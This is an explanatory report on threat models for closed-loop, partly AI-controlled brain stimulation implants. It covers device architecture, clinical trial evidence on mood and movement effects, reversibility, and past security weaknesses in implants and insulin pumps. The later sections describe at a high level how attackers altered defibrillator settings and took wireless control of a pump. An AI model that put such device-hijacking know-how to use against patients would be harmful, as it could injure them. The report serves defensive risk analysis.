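# Threat models for AI systems that can stimulate the human brain

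## AI-controlled brain stimulation and how threat models work

A neurostimulator is a device, usually implanted, that delivers controlled stimulation to the brain or nerves. The best-known kind of stimulation is deep brain stimulation (DBS), which doctors use mainly to treat Parkinson's disease, a disorder that causes slowness, stiffness and tremor. A surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain, and a battery-powered generator, usually in the chest, sends electrical pulses through them. In most patients, the pulses stay at the strength a clinician last set. Some newer devices also record brain activity and adjust their own output in response. This is called closed-loop stimulation, or adaptive DBS when the device is a deep brain stimulator.

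Deep brain stimulation (DBS) has been in use for decades. *A Reflection on Movement Disorders Fellowship Training in Deep Brain Stimulation* dates the first US approval, for tremor, to 1997. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved further brain targets for Parkinson's disease in 2002. It later allowed DBS for the muscle disorder dystonia (2003), obsessive-compulsive disorder (2009) and epilepsy (2018).

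All these devices have write access, meaning they can directly change activity in a person's nervous system through electrical, magnetic, ultrasonic or optical stimulation. Stimulation can change movement and sometimes mood and judgement, so it matters a great deal who or what sets its strength. A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, who or what threatens it, which parts of the system the threat could come through, and how bad each failure would be. Building one for an implant starts with the parts of the device.

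### The parts of a neurostimulator

A modern system can have five parts, although many systems lack the last one or two:

- Leads: insulated wires that end in several metal contacts inside the brain. In the Percept, a stimulator made by the US company Medtronic, the same leads deliver pulses and record brain activity.
- Pulse generator: a sealed case that holds the battery, the circuits that make the pulses, a recording chip, some memory and a radio. The Percept can store averages of a chosen brain signal for up to 60 days.
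- Programmer: the external device, often a tablet, with which a clinician chooses the contacts, the strength of stimulation and its limits.
- Patient app: a phone app or handheld remote with a narrower set of functions, such as checking the battery or switching between settings that the clinician has allowed.
- Cloud service: the manufacturer's servers, which can store recordings and, in some systems, let a clinician review or adjust treatment from a distance.

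Software can change an implant's capabilities long after surgery. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes the Percept's adaptive function as already present in the implanted hardware, and says software could unlock it. A threat model based on what the device did at the time of surgery can therefore go out of date even if the hardware stays the same.

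### One cycle of closed-loop stimulation

A closed-loop device repeats the same four steps for as long as it runs. In the Percept they work as follows.

1. Sense. The contacts pick up the combined electrical activity of the brain cells around them, and a chip samples it 250 times a second.
2. Compute a biomarker. A biomarker is a measured brain signal that stands in for a symptom or mental state. The device calculates how strong the activity is within a narrow band of frequencies that the clinician has picked for that patient. The band usually lies in the beta range, about 13 to 30 cycles per second, where activity tends to be strong when medication has worn off and movement is slow.
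3. Decide. The controller, the rule or learned model that decides when and how strongly to stimulate, compares the biomarker with one or two thresholds.
4. Stimulate. The generator raises, lowers or holds the strength of the pulses. The pulses alter brain activity, and the altered activity is what the device senses next.

The Percept has two adaptive modes. With a single threshold, stimulation takes about a quarter of a second to rise to an upper limit when the beta signal is above the threshold, or to fall to a lower limit when it is below. With two thresholds, stimulation changes gradually over minutes, rising when the signal is above the higher threshold and falling when it is below the lower one. It stays constant when the signal is between them.

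In both modes, the clinician fixes upper and lower limits for each patient in advance. These limits form a simple safe envelope, a range of settings that the controller cannot leave. Earlier studies let stimulation fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms occasionally came back. Stanslaski and colleagues therefore had clinicians choose a lower limit that still gave acceptable relief.

The sensing step can go wrong because heartbeats and body movements produce electrical signals that can leak into the band the device measures. As a safeguard, the Percept averages the signal and responds only after it has stayed across a threshold for a set time. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, judge that such safeguards do too little against movement and outside interference, and warn that stray signals can wrongly trigger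 or suppress stimulation.

### Three kinds of controller

For a threat model, the most useful way to sort controllers is by who can change the rule, and when.

The adaptive DBS systems that patients use today follow a fixed threshold rule, which changes only when a clinician changes it. A few numbers fully describe the rule's behaviour, so a reviewer can work out in advance what it will do for any biomarker reading. The rule involves no machine learning, so the term "AI-controlled" fits these systems only loosely.

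Research on patients has only partly reached the stage of using models trained in advance, which engineers fit to recordings and then freeze before use. Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026), in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson’s disease*, recorded brain signals from 35 patients and trained a model for each patient to detect whether they were sitting, standing or walking. On a measure that penalises both missed and false detections, models trained on recordings from untreated patients scored 66.5%, but they scored only 38.2% once the patients were receiving medication and stimulation, which is not far above guessing among three options. Using a separate model for each treatment state restored most of the accuracy. A single model for all states did not, and neither did a model trained across patients.

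Four patients then took part in a feasibility test on a real implant. The implant could follow only one frequency band on each side of the brain and could respond only when the signal crossed a threshold. The learned models helped the researchers choose which band to follow, and a threshold rule controlled the stimulation. In animals, learned models already run on the device itself. *A wireless and battery-less implant for multimodal closed-loop neuromodulation in small animals* describes an implant with a compressed deep-learning module. *A Bidirectional Neural Interface With Direct On-Device Neuromorphic Decoding for Closed-Loop Optogenetics* describes a head-mounted device for rodents that accepts new models over a wireless link.

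A model that keeps learning continues to change during use, as data from the patient come in. No approved adaptive DBS system works this way, and Koeglsperger and colleagues list AI-driven control among the field's longer-term goals. Brain signals shift with medication, disease progression and long-term stimulation, so clinicians have to recheck thresholds from time to time. A learning controller could do this continuously, but the version running a year later would be one that nobody had tested before release.

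### The ADAPT-PD trial and the approvals of 2025

The main evidence on adaptive DBS in daily life comes from ADAPT-PD, a trial of the Percept. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Medtronic employees, reports the results. The trial enrolled 68people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already stable on continuous DBS. Patients who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days in each, in random order and without knowing which was running, while those who tolerated only one mode used only that one. Participants could then stay on their chosen mode for another ten months.

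The trial had a modest goal, which was for at least half of the participants to have roughly as many good hours per day as they had on continuous DBS, according to their own diaries. A good hour meant well-controlled symptoms without troublesome involuntary movements. The investigators set the allowed margin after the fact, as a loss of less than two hours a day, and 91% of participants stayed within this margin in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode. The single-threshold mode used 15% less electrical energy than continuous DBS, and the dual-threshold mode showed no clear saving. Koeglsperger and colleagues give different figures for the same trial, 13% and 11%. All but one of the side effects of stimulation resolved during set-up and adjustment, and the investigators saw no serious device-related events.

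The trial's design limits what these results can support. Participants knew they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, which can bias diary entries. The analysis left out about a third of those enrolled because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal was too poor. Anyone who went back to continuous DBS left the trial, so the long-term group consisted of people whom the treatment suited. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if all 68 people had used the adaptive modes without a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The trial tested the device as a treatment, and nobody tried to interfere with it.

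Individual results varied widely. In dual-threshold mode, 22 patients had more good hours than before and 13 had fewer; in single-threshold mode, 13 had more and 16 had fewer. Patients were almost as likely to choose an adaptive mode that gave them fewer good hours as one that gave them more. They may have valued something the diary does not record, such as steadier days. Koeglsperger and colleagues find that adaptive stimulation benefits some patients with Parkinson's disease but has not been established as clearly superior to constant stimulation. Miao (2026), a review of closed-loop stimulation across many conditions, therefore overstates the evidence for Parkinson's disease when it says that closed-loop stimulation works better than constant stimulation.

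Regulators began approving adaptive systems before the full results were published. In January 2025, Medtronic announced that its system had been approved in the European Union and the United Kingdom (Medtronic, 2025). On 24 February, it announced FDA approval for Parkinson's disease (Medtronic, 2025). AJMC's *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Technology Receives FDA Approval for Parkinson Disease* (2025) reported that people who already had a Percept implant could receive the new function. In July 2026, the Italian company Newronika announced that its own adaptive system had received the European CE mark, which permits sale in the EU (Newronika, 2026).

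Closed-loop brain stimulation itself is older. In 2013, the FDA approved the RNS System, a responsive stimulator from the US company NeuroPace, for adults with drug-resistant epilepsy. Its generator, implanted in the skull, detects patterns of brain activity that a physician has selected for each patient and responds with short bursts of stimulation, so it too follows preset rules.

### An implant controlled over the internet

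In 2026 researchers in South Korea showed that a command sent from another continent can operate a brain implant. Their paper, *IoT-enabled wireless neural implant for chronic, programmable neuropharmacology and optogenetics*, appeared in *Science Advances* on 29 July. They tested the implant in rats over four weeks, according to *Neural Implant in Korea Remotely Controlled from the United States*, an announcement by their university, KAIST. The implant releases drugs through a tiny channel. It also uses light, rather than electrodes, to stimulate brain cells that researchers have genetically altered to respond to it, which counts as write access.

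Öz (2026), in *A Brain Implant in Korea Was Just Controlled From The US*, reports that the command travelled over the internet from Chicago to a laboratory computer in Daejeon, which sent it to the implant by radio. The system responded in about 109 milliseconds on average. In a separate experiment, rats given cocaine while the implant's light was active did not develop the usual preference for the place where they received it. Jae-Woong Jeong, who led the work, calls the implant a research platform and says that its long-term safety in the human brain has yet to be shown.

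The demonstration is relevant to human devices mainly because of that laboratory computer. An implant with only a short-range radio can be reached from anywhere if a nearby computer is online and relays commands to it. A phone running a patient app could also relay commands.

### Where stimulation ends and persuasion begins

Speech, pictures and music also change brain activity, but they do so through the senses, and counting them as write access would make the term cover all communication. A person can doubt a message, ignore it or ask someone else about it, whereas a pulse from an electrode acts directly on nerve cells and gives the patient no claim to evaluate. The patient may not even know that anything has changed, because a fast change in strength can cause tingling but a slow one may go unnoticed.

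By this test, a magnetic coil held against the scalp has write access even though nothing is implanted, while a virtual-reality headset does not, however immersive it is. Flashing lights that trigger a seizure are harder to classify because they work without conveying any message. They fall outside the definition here because they stimulate the nervous system only through the senses.

Distinguishing stimulation from communication does not establish which is more dangerous, and persuasion by chatbots may well reach far more people. The distinction matters within a single product because the two functions call for different protections. An app communicates when it shows a patient an encouraging sentence and stimulates when it instructs the generator to raise the current.

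### What a threat model contains

Security engineers developed threat models to think about attackers, while safety engineers have their own methods for analysing accidents. A model for a brain implant needs both, because a malicious command and a software fault can produce the same current at the same electrode. It has seven parts:

- Assets are the things worth protecting. For an implant they include the patient's health, the patient's control over treatment, the recordings of brain activity and the continued working of the therapy.
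- Adversaries are people or organisations that might interfere on purpose. A useful entry states what they want and what access and skill they have. Unauthorised control of a brain implant, or hijacking, has its own name in the research literature, "brainjacking".
- Entry points are the places where data or commands cross into the system, such as a radio link, a clinician's tablet or an update server. In a closed-loop device the sensed signal is one as well, since whatever changes the signal changes the stimulation.
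- Failures without an adversary are harms that need no ill will, from a broken lead to a controller that does exactly what its designers specified and still makes the patient worse.
- Severity is how bad a failure would be, including how long the harm lasts and whether it can be undone.
- Likelihood is how probable the failure is within a stated period and group of patients.
- Defences are the measures that prevent a failure, reveal it or limit the damage.

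A recent patient report shows why a threat model should include accidents. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a blogger with an adaptive implant describes several weeks in which the system often dropped to the lowest strength the clinic had allowed, a setting suited to sleep. According to the blogger, this happens when the device fails to pick up a strong enough beta signal. That is plausible because a weak beta signal normally means that symptoms are under control, and a controller that follows a threshold rule would respond the same way to a signal the device failed to detect. One person's account cannot show how common the problem is, but it describes a failure that involved no attacker and no setting outside the approved range.

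Other closed-loop implants face similar problems. *Soft bioelectronics for wireless drug delivery*, a 2026 review, describes an experimental system in which wearable electronics detect a seizure and signal an implant to release a drug. According to the review, such systems should avoid false alarms and missed seizures, and should fail safely when the drug runs out.

Likelihood is the hardest part of a threat model to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a battery or lead fails by counting failures in devices already in use. There is no such record for deliberate attacks, and attackers can adapt to defenses. Analysts usually judge how much access, skill and equipment an attack would need instead, which lets them compare threats but doesn't give them a true probability.

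### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security divides what it protects into three properties, and each has a specific meaning for an implant.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the brain recordings, stimulation settings and treatment history that the device holds or transmits. It matters more for closed-loop devices because they record continuously. Koeglsperger and colleagues count privacy and the ownership of such data among the open ethical problems of adaptive DBS.

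Integrity means that settings, software, commands and recorded signals are accurate and that only authorised people can change them. If a system can stimulate the brain, a loss of integrity can physically affect the brain, even when nobody has forged a command. For example, if movement contaminates the recorded signal, a controller that nobody has tampered with will work as designed but respond to a false reading.

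Availability means the therapy works when the patient needs it, and the patient or a clinician can adjust or stop it. A flat battery or a programmer that cannot connect during an emergency is a loss of availability.

The three can conflict. Strict checks on who may connect to an implant protect integrity, but they can shut out an emergency doctor who has never met the patient. Refusing access in a doubtful case is usually safe for a bank, but it may be dangerous for a patient whose implant is doing harm.

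### The example device

To make the abstract categories concrete, this section uses an imaginary closed-loop implant for depression, which is more ambitious than any approved device. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe adaptive stimulation for non-motor symptoms as still exploratory and find only weak and inconsistent links between beta activity and mood. The device would therefore need a different biomarker, a score that a learned model computes from several brain signals as a proxy for how depressed the patient is.

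| Part | What it does | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing lead | Records activity from a region linked to mood | The accuracy of the depression score |
| Stimulating lead | Delivers pulses to a second region | Where in the brain the stimulation acts |
| Implanted generator | Runs the current version of the controller, stores the limits, makes the pulses | Whether stimulation stays within its limits |
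| Patient app | Collects daily mood ratings, shows the device's status, passes data and updates between implant and cloud | The patient's view of the treatment and the link to the internet |
| Clinic programmer | Lets the psychiatrist set limits and switch functions on or off | Medical control over the device |
| Cloud service | Stores recordings and ratings, and retrains the controller on them | What the next version of the controller will do |

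The device runs two loops at different speeds. In the fast loop, the generator senses, computes the score, decides and stimulates, all inside the body and within limits the psychiatrist has set. In the slow loop, the app uploads recordings and mood ratings, and the cloud service retrains the controller every few weeks and sends the new version through the phone to the implant. The controller is therefore a frozen, pretrained model between updates, but over a year it keeps learning through retraining.

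A mistake in the fast loop affects one patient and may correct itself at the next reading, but one in the slow loop, whether from bad data, a training error or an intruder, affects every decision until the next update. If the manufacturer trains one controller for all its patients, a mistake in the slow loop affects all of them.

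## What stimulation can change in a person

The harm from a failure depends on what stimulation can do to a person. Trials of stimulation for depression give the most direct evidence on mood. Doctors have also recorded psychiatric side effects in patients with Parkinson's disease and other disorders. Experiments that try to create sensations show how finely researchers can control what a person experiences.

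### Constant stimulation for depression

DBS for depression is still experimental. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) reports that no regulator had approved it by mid-2025. Trials usually report response, which is a fall of at least half in a patient's score on a depression scale, and remission, which is a score low enough that few symptoms remain. The most informative trials compare active stimulation with sham stimulation, in which the patient has the implant but receives no treatment from it.

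The two largest sham-controlled trials of deep brain stimulation for depression found no significant benefit. Krystal, Chang and colleagues summarise both in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. In the smaller trial of 29 patients, 20% responded to active stimulation and 14% to sham. In the larger trial of 90 patients, the figures were 20% and 17%, and the investigators stopped the trial halfway because it was unlikely to succeed.

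Results were more encouraging in a Dutch trial of stimulation for depression, where 10 of 25 participants improved significantly, according to the 2026 review *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. When the researchers later switched stimulation off without telling patients, depression scores worsened significantly, according to the research-summary site National Elf Service. Figee and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which half of 275 patients were long-term responders. Much of the long-term evidence is open-label, meaning patients and doctors know the stimulation is on, so expectation and extra medical attention may account for part of the improvement.

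The worsening in the blinded phase is good evidence that the current itself was sustaining some patients' mood. The failed trials show that the same approach does not work reliably across a group. Krystal and colleagues suggest two reasons: patients differ in their symptoms and in the brain circuits behind them, and improvement takes so long that clinicians struggle to tell whether a setting is working. Researchers working on closed-loop stimulation try to solve both problems by choosing the site for each patient and stimulating only when symptoms worsen.

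### The first closed-loop patient

Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues tried this at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and reported the results in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (2021). Their patient was a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Several combinations of antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors induce a brief seizure under anaesthetic, had all failed.

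Surgeons first placed ten temporary electrodes in her brain. For ten days, the team stimulated different sites and recorded her brain activity while she rated her symptoms 335 times. A trained model then identified her worse periods with about 77% accuracy from a fast rhythm in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. In a second operation, surgeons implanted the NeuroPace system, which was already sold to treat epilepsy. One lead sensed the rhythm in the amygdala and another stimulated a region involved in reward. Each time the rhythm crossed a threshold, the device delivered a short burst of stimulation. The team set a daily limit on these bursts to protect her sleep.

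Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days. Several months later it fell below 10, which counts as remission. Her own ratings dropped the morning after treatment began. By comparison, about 3.5% of people with treatment-resistant depression reach remission within a year of usual care.

The stimulation that worked was too weak for the patient to feel, so a device can change someone's mood without any sensation to warn them. UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021) reports that the benefits depended on the site stimulated and on the patient's mental state at the time. Stimulation reduced anxiety at some sites, while at others it raised energy or restored pleasure in everyday activities.

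The number of times the device detected the biomarker accounted for 59% of the variation in her depression ratings and 52% of the variation in her anxiety ratings, so the controller was responding to both. The study had no sham phase during treatment, and the clinicians sometimes knew which settings they were assessing. Scangos and colleagues say that one patient cannot establish whether the treatment works.

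She was part of the PReSiDio trial, which is meant to test the method in 12 people. According to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025), participants have temporary mapping, then a permanent implant and a period of tuning, and finally a blinded phase that compares three conditions. The trial began in July 2019. In August 2026, its registry entry, *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression* (2019), still listed it as recruiting and gave a main completion date in 2030.

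Krystal and colleagues, who run the trial, conclude from early findings that mood biomarkers exist and that stimulation can have an immediate antidepressant effect. They give no response rate for the group, so the evidence for a strong response still comes largely from a single case. UCSF is also preparing to test the method in bipolar depression, according to its *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*. People with bipolar disorder are prone to mania, so a controller that raises mood needs particular care in that group.

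### The Cambridge and Shanghai trial

In November 2025, researchers from Cambridge and Shanghai published *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers predict therapeutic outcomes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports results from 26 people with severe depression selected from 524 candidates. Constant stimulation reached two neighbouring brain regions, one involved in anxiety and long-lasting stress and the other in reward. Doctors adjusted each patient's settings about every two weeks.

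After an average of 19 months, 13 of the 26 patients (50%) had responded, and nine of those (35% of the whole group) were in remission. This part of the trial was open-label.

The team also looked for a signal that a future closed-loop device could follow, and chose theta activity, a brain rhythm of four to eight cycles per second. Among the 17 patients with usable recordings, those with less theta activity before treatment tended to improve more. This measurement accounted for between a third and just over half of the variation in depression scores at three months, depending on the scale. It did not predict who would regain the ability to feel pleasure.

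A brain signal can predict who will benefit from stimulation without showing how a person feels now. In the University of Cambridge press release *Deep brain stimulation successful for one in two patients*, Valerie Voon, who helped lead the study, says that theta activity tracks anxiety in real time and proposes increasing stimulation when theta is high. The study's paper gives weaker support for this. In 110 recordings from nine patients, theta rose and fell with anxiety but accounted for only about 6% of the variation, and it had no significant link with mood at that moment. A controller that followed theta would respond mostly to something other than what the patient felt.

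The trial also included a controlled phase, in which each patient had two weeks of active stimulation and two weeks of sham. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis-Nucleus Accumbens Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression*, reports that active stimulation did better than sham by 9.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 13.5). Wang and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that they have submitted the full results elsewhere, but no journal version seems to have appeared.

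A difference of that size would be large, but patients could tell which kind of stimulation they were getting, so the blinding had partly failed. An earlier double-blind trial in eight patients, *No Consistent Antidepressant Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation of the Bed Nucleus*, found no consistent benefit from stimulating a similar target. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to the trial's small size and to settings that doctors could not tailor to each patient.

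### The Zhejiang University study

DeepAxtiv, announced on 24 November 2026, comes closer to the example device. The system, from a team at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, selects a stimulation site for each patient, turns brain activity into a measure of depressive symptoms and adjusts the stimulation in response. The team says that all six patients in its first trial responded, that five reached remission, and that the effect appeared within one to eight weeks. *China's DeepAxtiv Brain Implant Reports 100% Response in Early Depression Trial* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team used the usual definitions of response and remission on the Hamilton scale, a common depression rating.

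The Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* called these results significantly better than the international average, which is a response rate of about 54% and a remission rate of about 41% (江, 2026, *我国科研团队利用脑机接口精准治疗难治性抑郁症*). Six patients are too few to support that comparison. Even if every reported outcome is accurate, six responses out of six are statistically compatible with a true response rate as low as 54%, and five remissions out of six with a true remission rate as low as 36%.

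*Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients ... into remission* (Inside BCI, 2026) notes that the study had no control group and that the team has not published a paper. The team's leader founded the company bringing the system to market. Inside BCI considers the best evidence to be a test in one patient, a 30-year-old woman whose symptoms changed markedly when the team switched stimulation off and eased when they switched it back on. Nobody reported that she was unaware of the switching, so expectation could have contributed.

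The results also don't show how much the closed loop contributed. Careful site selection might explain most of the benefit, even if the automatic adjustment did nothing. Zhang Hongjian, a medical-device researcher in Shanghai who was not involved, told the business news service Yicai that the team should test site selection, symptom sensing and automatic adjustment separately (邹, 2026, *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破*). A threat model for such a system also needs to separate these components, because the automatic adjustment introduces the new risk. The company plans larger trials in 2027.

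### Unintended psychiatric effects

Most of what doctors know about unwanted changes comes from Parkinson's disease, for which far more people have had DBS. Temel and colleagues (2006) pooled studies of 1,398 patients who had stimulation on both sides of the brain at the most common Parkinson's target. About 4% developed mania or its milder form, hypomania, and about 8% developed depression. Anxiety disorders affected fewer than 2%. Researchers checked for these problems with varying care, and Parkinson's disease and its drugs can cause all of them. The figures therefore measure how often the problems followed surgery, which may differ from how often stimulation caused them.

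Mania is an abnormally elevated or irritable mood that can bring little need for sleep, reckless spending and great confidence in bad plans. A person in this state may feel better than ever and so not report a problem, which complicates monitoring and consent. Mania is a concern for any device designed to lift mood. An industry source quoted by 邹 mentions manic-depressive signs during follow-up after DBS for depression, but doesn't give a rate.

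Impaired impulse control can be harder to spot. In *Hold Your Horses*, Frank and colleagues (2007) asked people with Parkinson's disease to choose between options whose value they had learned by trial and error. People normally slow down when two options are almost equally good. The patients did so with their deep brain stimulators off but not with them on. The stimulation removed a pause that would have given them time to weigh the choice, but it didn't implant a preference. Outside the laboratory, self-control worsens in some patients after surgery and improves in others. It can improve because Parkinson's drugs can themselves cause compulsive gambling or spending, and stimulation often allows doctors to lower the dose. A single rate for impulse-control problems would hide these opposite effects.

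Other reactions appear mainly in reports of individual patients, which prove that an effect can occur but give no idea how often:

- Pathological crying: Okun and colleagues (2004) described a patient with Parkinson's disease in whom stimulation brought on crying without a matching feeling of sadness.
- Sudden despair: Bejjani and colleagues (1999) described a woman with no psychiatric history who became deeply sad within seconds of stimulation starting. The feeling lifted within 90 seconds of its stopping.
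- Fear and panic: Shapira and colleagues (2006) reported a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder in whom stimulation repeatedly produced both.

Many side effects disappear when a clinician changes the settings. In the ADAPT-PD trial, the only one that did not was a case of mild insomnia, according to HMP Global Learning Network. But clinicians in that trial were monitoring participants for side effects, so it provides little evidence about what happens when someone's stimulation changes without monitoring.

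The same caution applies to the 4% figure for mania, because it comes from patients whose doctors were trying to avoid mania and stepped in when they saw it. A faulty controller or an intruder would not be restrained in this way, so the rate in ordinary care is a poor guide to the risk from either.

### Writing an image into the visual cortex

Perception is a stricter test of control than mood because a person can report exactly what they perceived. *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* (University of California, Santa Barbara, August 2026) describes an experiment with a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight after a brain injury. Surgeons had placed an array of 96 electrodes in his visual cortex, the area that processes signals from the eyes. The array could both stimulate the cortex and record its response.

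The researchers trained a deep neural network to predict how his cortex would respond to a pattern of stimulation, taking into account the cortex's activity just beforehand. They then chose a pattern of brain activity and searched for the stimulation that the network predicted would produce it. This method produced the intended activity more accurately and with less current than conventional methods.

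The man saw phosphenes, spots of light that stimulation can produce without any light entering the eye. The activity recorded after each stimulation predicted the phosphenes' shape, size, brightness and colour better than the stimulation settings did. A log of what a device delivered may therefore be an incomplete record of what the patient experienced.

The study shows that a learned model can make brain stimulation more precise, and that the gain comes from modelling an individual's brain. It involved a single participant, an electrode array in his head and a good deal of laboratory work. Controlling a pattern of activity in a small patch of cortex falls far short of making someone see a picture, and even further short of giving them an idea.

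### How precise control could be

In *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (Kozai, 2026), the neural engineer Takashi Kozai argues that mind control is out of reach. He compares normal communication in the brain to one office in a building sending a request to another that knows how to answer it. Stimulation is more like putting a charge on the wires in the walls. Every connected office notices something, but nobody can tell who sent the message or what it means.

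When researchers stimulate the part of the brain that represents the hand, people report buzzing from one electrode, tapping from the next and coolness from one farther away. When researchers stimulate the visual area, people see separate spots that do not form a face. Kozai says that it takes months to get one such sensation from one electrode, and that a convincing artificial world would need millions of electrodes, more than a skull could hold without serious damage to the brain.

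Specific thoughts would be even harder to produce. A belief about a neighbour draws on memory, language, emotion and other functions, which depend on activity across many brain regions. No one knows which pattern of activity would amount to that belief in a given person, so even an attacker with perfect electrodes would not know which pattern to produce. None of the trials above comes close to installing a belief or an intention.

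Stimulation does not have to be precise to change a person's behaviour. Alcohol affects the whole brain and conveys no specific idea, yet it changes what people say, buy and agree to. Stimulation can similarly make someone more energetic, less anxious or quicker to decide, and their own memories and circumstances then shape what they do. For example, someone already considering a risky investment may become more likely to make it if stimulation lifts their mood.

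Kozai's examples come from touch and vision, where success means matching a detailed pattern. Mood has no comparable pattern to match, and stimulation through a few electrode contacts in one region was enough to change it in the San Francisco patient. The wiring that makes stimulation imprecise can also spread its effects widely. Scangos and colleagues found that the site they stimulated influenced many distant parts of the brain.

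The two positions are compatible because they concern different outcomes. The coarseness of stimulation is a good reason to give a low rank to threats that require specific thoughts, such as making a patient vote for a particular candidate, but a poor reason to dismiss threats that require only a change in mood, fear or restraint. Coarseness also limits how well an attacker could predict the result, since the response differs between people and, in the UCSF work, with the patient's state at the time. This unpredictability also makes accidental harm more likely, so it offers patients little reassurance.

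### How far the effects reverse

Clinicians often describe DBS as reversible because they can switch it off, unlike older operations that destroy brain tissue. Some effects end within seconds or minutes, as the woman's sudden despair did, but others last longer. In the Shanghai trial, some patients who had active stimulation first still had low theta activity during the sham weeks that followed, which suggests that the effect of the stimulation had carried over. Switching DBS off can also harm a patient who depends on it.

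Long-term stimulation may also change the brain's structure. In June 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported what they called the first direct evidence that deep brain stimulation remodels white matter, the nerve fibres that connect brain regions (Mount Sinai's *Deep Brain Stimulation Remodels Brain Wiring and Alters Functional Changes to Brain-Wide Networks*). They studied monkeys (Prada, 2026, *A Brain 'Pacemaker' Could Be in Your Future If You Have This Common Condition*). After stimulation at a target used for depression, the fibres of one pathway had more myelin, their insulating coating, and several brain-wide networks communicated differently (abstract of *Deep brain stimulation induces white matter remodeling*, 2026).

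The researchers think this remodelling may help patients recover, so it is not damage in itself. But it weakens the assumption that switching a device off returns the brain to its earlier state. The changes might still fade with time, or might not occur in people.

If stimulation alters a patient's judgement, the consequences of what they do in that state can outlast any effect on the brain. A clinician may be able to end a manic episode but not recover money the patient has given away or undo an injury. A threat model should therefore record separately how long the effect on the brain lasts and how long the consequences of the patient's actions last.

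The table applies this evidence to the example device. The device's stimulating lead sits in a region that influences mood, so effects on other functions are less certain and would depend on the lead's exact position.

| What could change | Evidence | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Good evidence that it can change in some patients; sham-controlled trials disagree about the average benefit | Partial: symptoms can return after stimulation stops, and some effects may carry over |
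| Elevated mood, including mania | About 4% of patients after DBS for Parkinson's disease; no reliable rate for depression | Often treatable, but actions during an episode may have lasting consequences |
| Anxiety, fear and panic | Relief at some sites in one UCSF patient; panic in a case report | Sudden reactions usually pass when stimulation stops; slower changes are less well studied |
| Energy and sleep | More energy in one patient with depression; insomnia in one patient with Parkinson's disease | Uncertain: the insomnia did not resolve after a change of settings |
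| Impulse control | Laboratory evidence in Parkinson's disease; clinical effects run in both directions | The laboratory effect was absent with stimulation off; debts or injuries may remain |
| Crying or sudden despair | Reports of individual patients; frequency unknown | Fast in the reported case of despair |
| Simple sensations, such as spots of light | Strong evidence from electrodes in sensory areas; unlikely from a lead placed for mood | Usually brief |
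| Specific beliefs or intentions | None | Not applicable |
| Connections between brain regions | Remodelling in monkeys | Unknown in people |

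## Documented weaknesses in implants and their equipment

Since 2008, researchers and manufacturers have published security weaknesses in medical implants and the equipment that controls them. Only a few concern neurostimulators. Most involve heart implants and insulin pumps, which are relevant because, like neurostimulators, they take commands by radio from an external device.

The same weaknesses recur across implants and their equipment. A device without authentication accepts commands without checking who sent them, which can directly affect treatment. A device without encryption stores or sends data that anyone who obtains it can read, which mainly threatens confidentiality. A default or shared password lets anyone who learns it use it on every unit that has the same one.

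### The 2008 defibrillator study

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. In 2008, Halperin and colleagues tested a Medtronic model that had been on sale since 2003. Scientific American's *Heart-Stopper* reports that the team could read unencrypted patient data over the radio link and change the settings that determine when the device gives a shock. By changing those settings, an attacker could make the device ignore a racing heart or shock a healthy one.

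The team used invented patient records and said the findings applied only to the model they tested. They knew of no patient harmed by an attacker, and they did not think people with implants, including neurostimulators, were in imminent danger.

In 2001 and 2006, the FDA reviewed two devices that researchers later broke into, a defibrillator and an insulin pump. According to *Medical Devices* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, the reviews considered accidental threats, such as electromagnetic interference, in four of eight areas of security, but did not consider deliberate attacks in any of them. The FDA told GAO that until recently it had not seen such attacks as a realistic possibility, and it agreed to reassess how it reviews software.

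### Insulin pumps from 2011 to 2019

An insulin pump sits outside the body and delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. In August 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, told a conference that he had taken wireless control of his own pump. An attacker could have used the same weakness to change a stranger's dose. Robertson (2011), in *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk*, reports that Radcliffe at first kept the maker's name secret. Three weeks later he named Medtronic, saying the company had ignored his attempts to report the problem.

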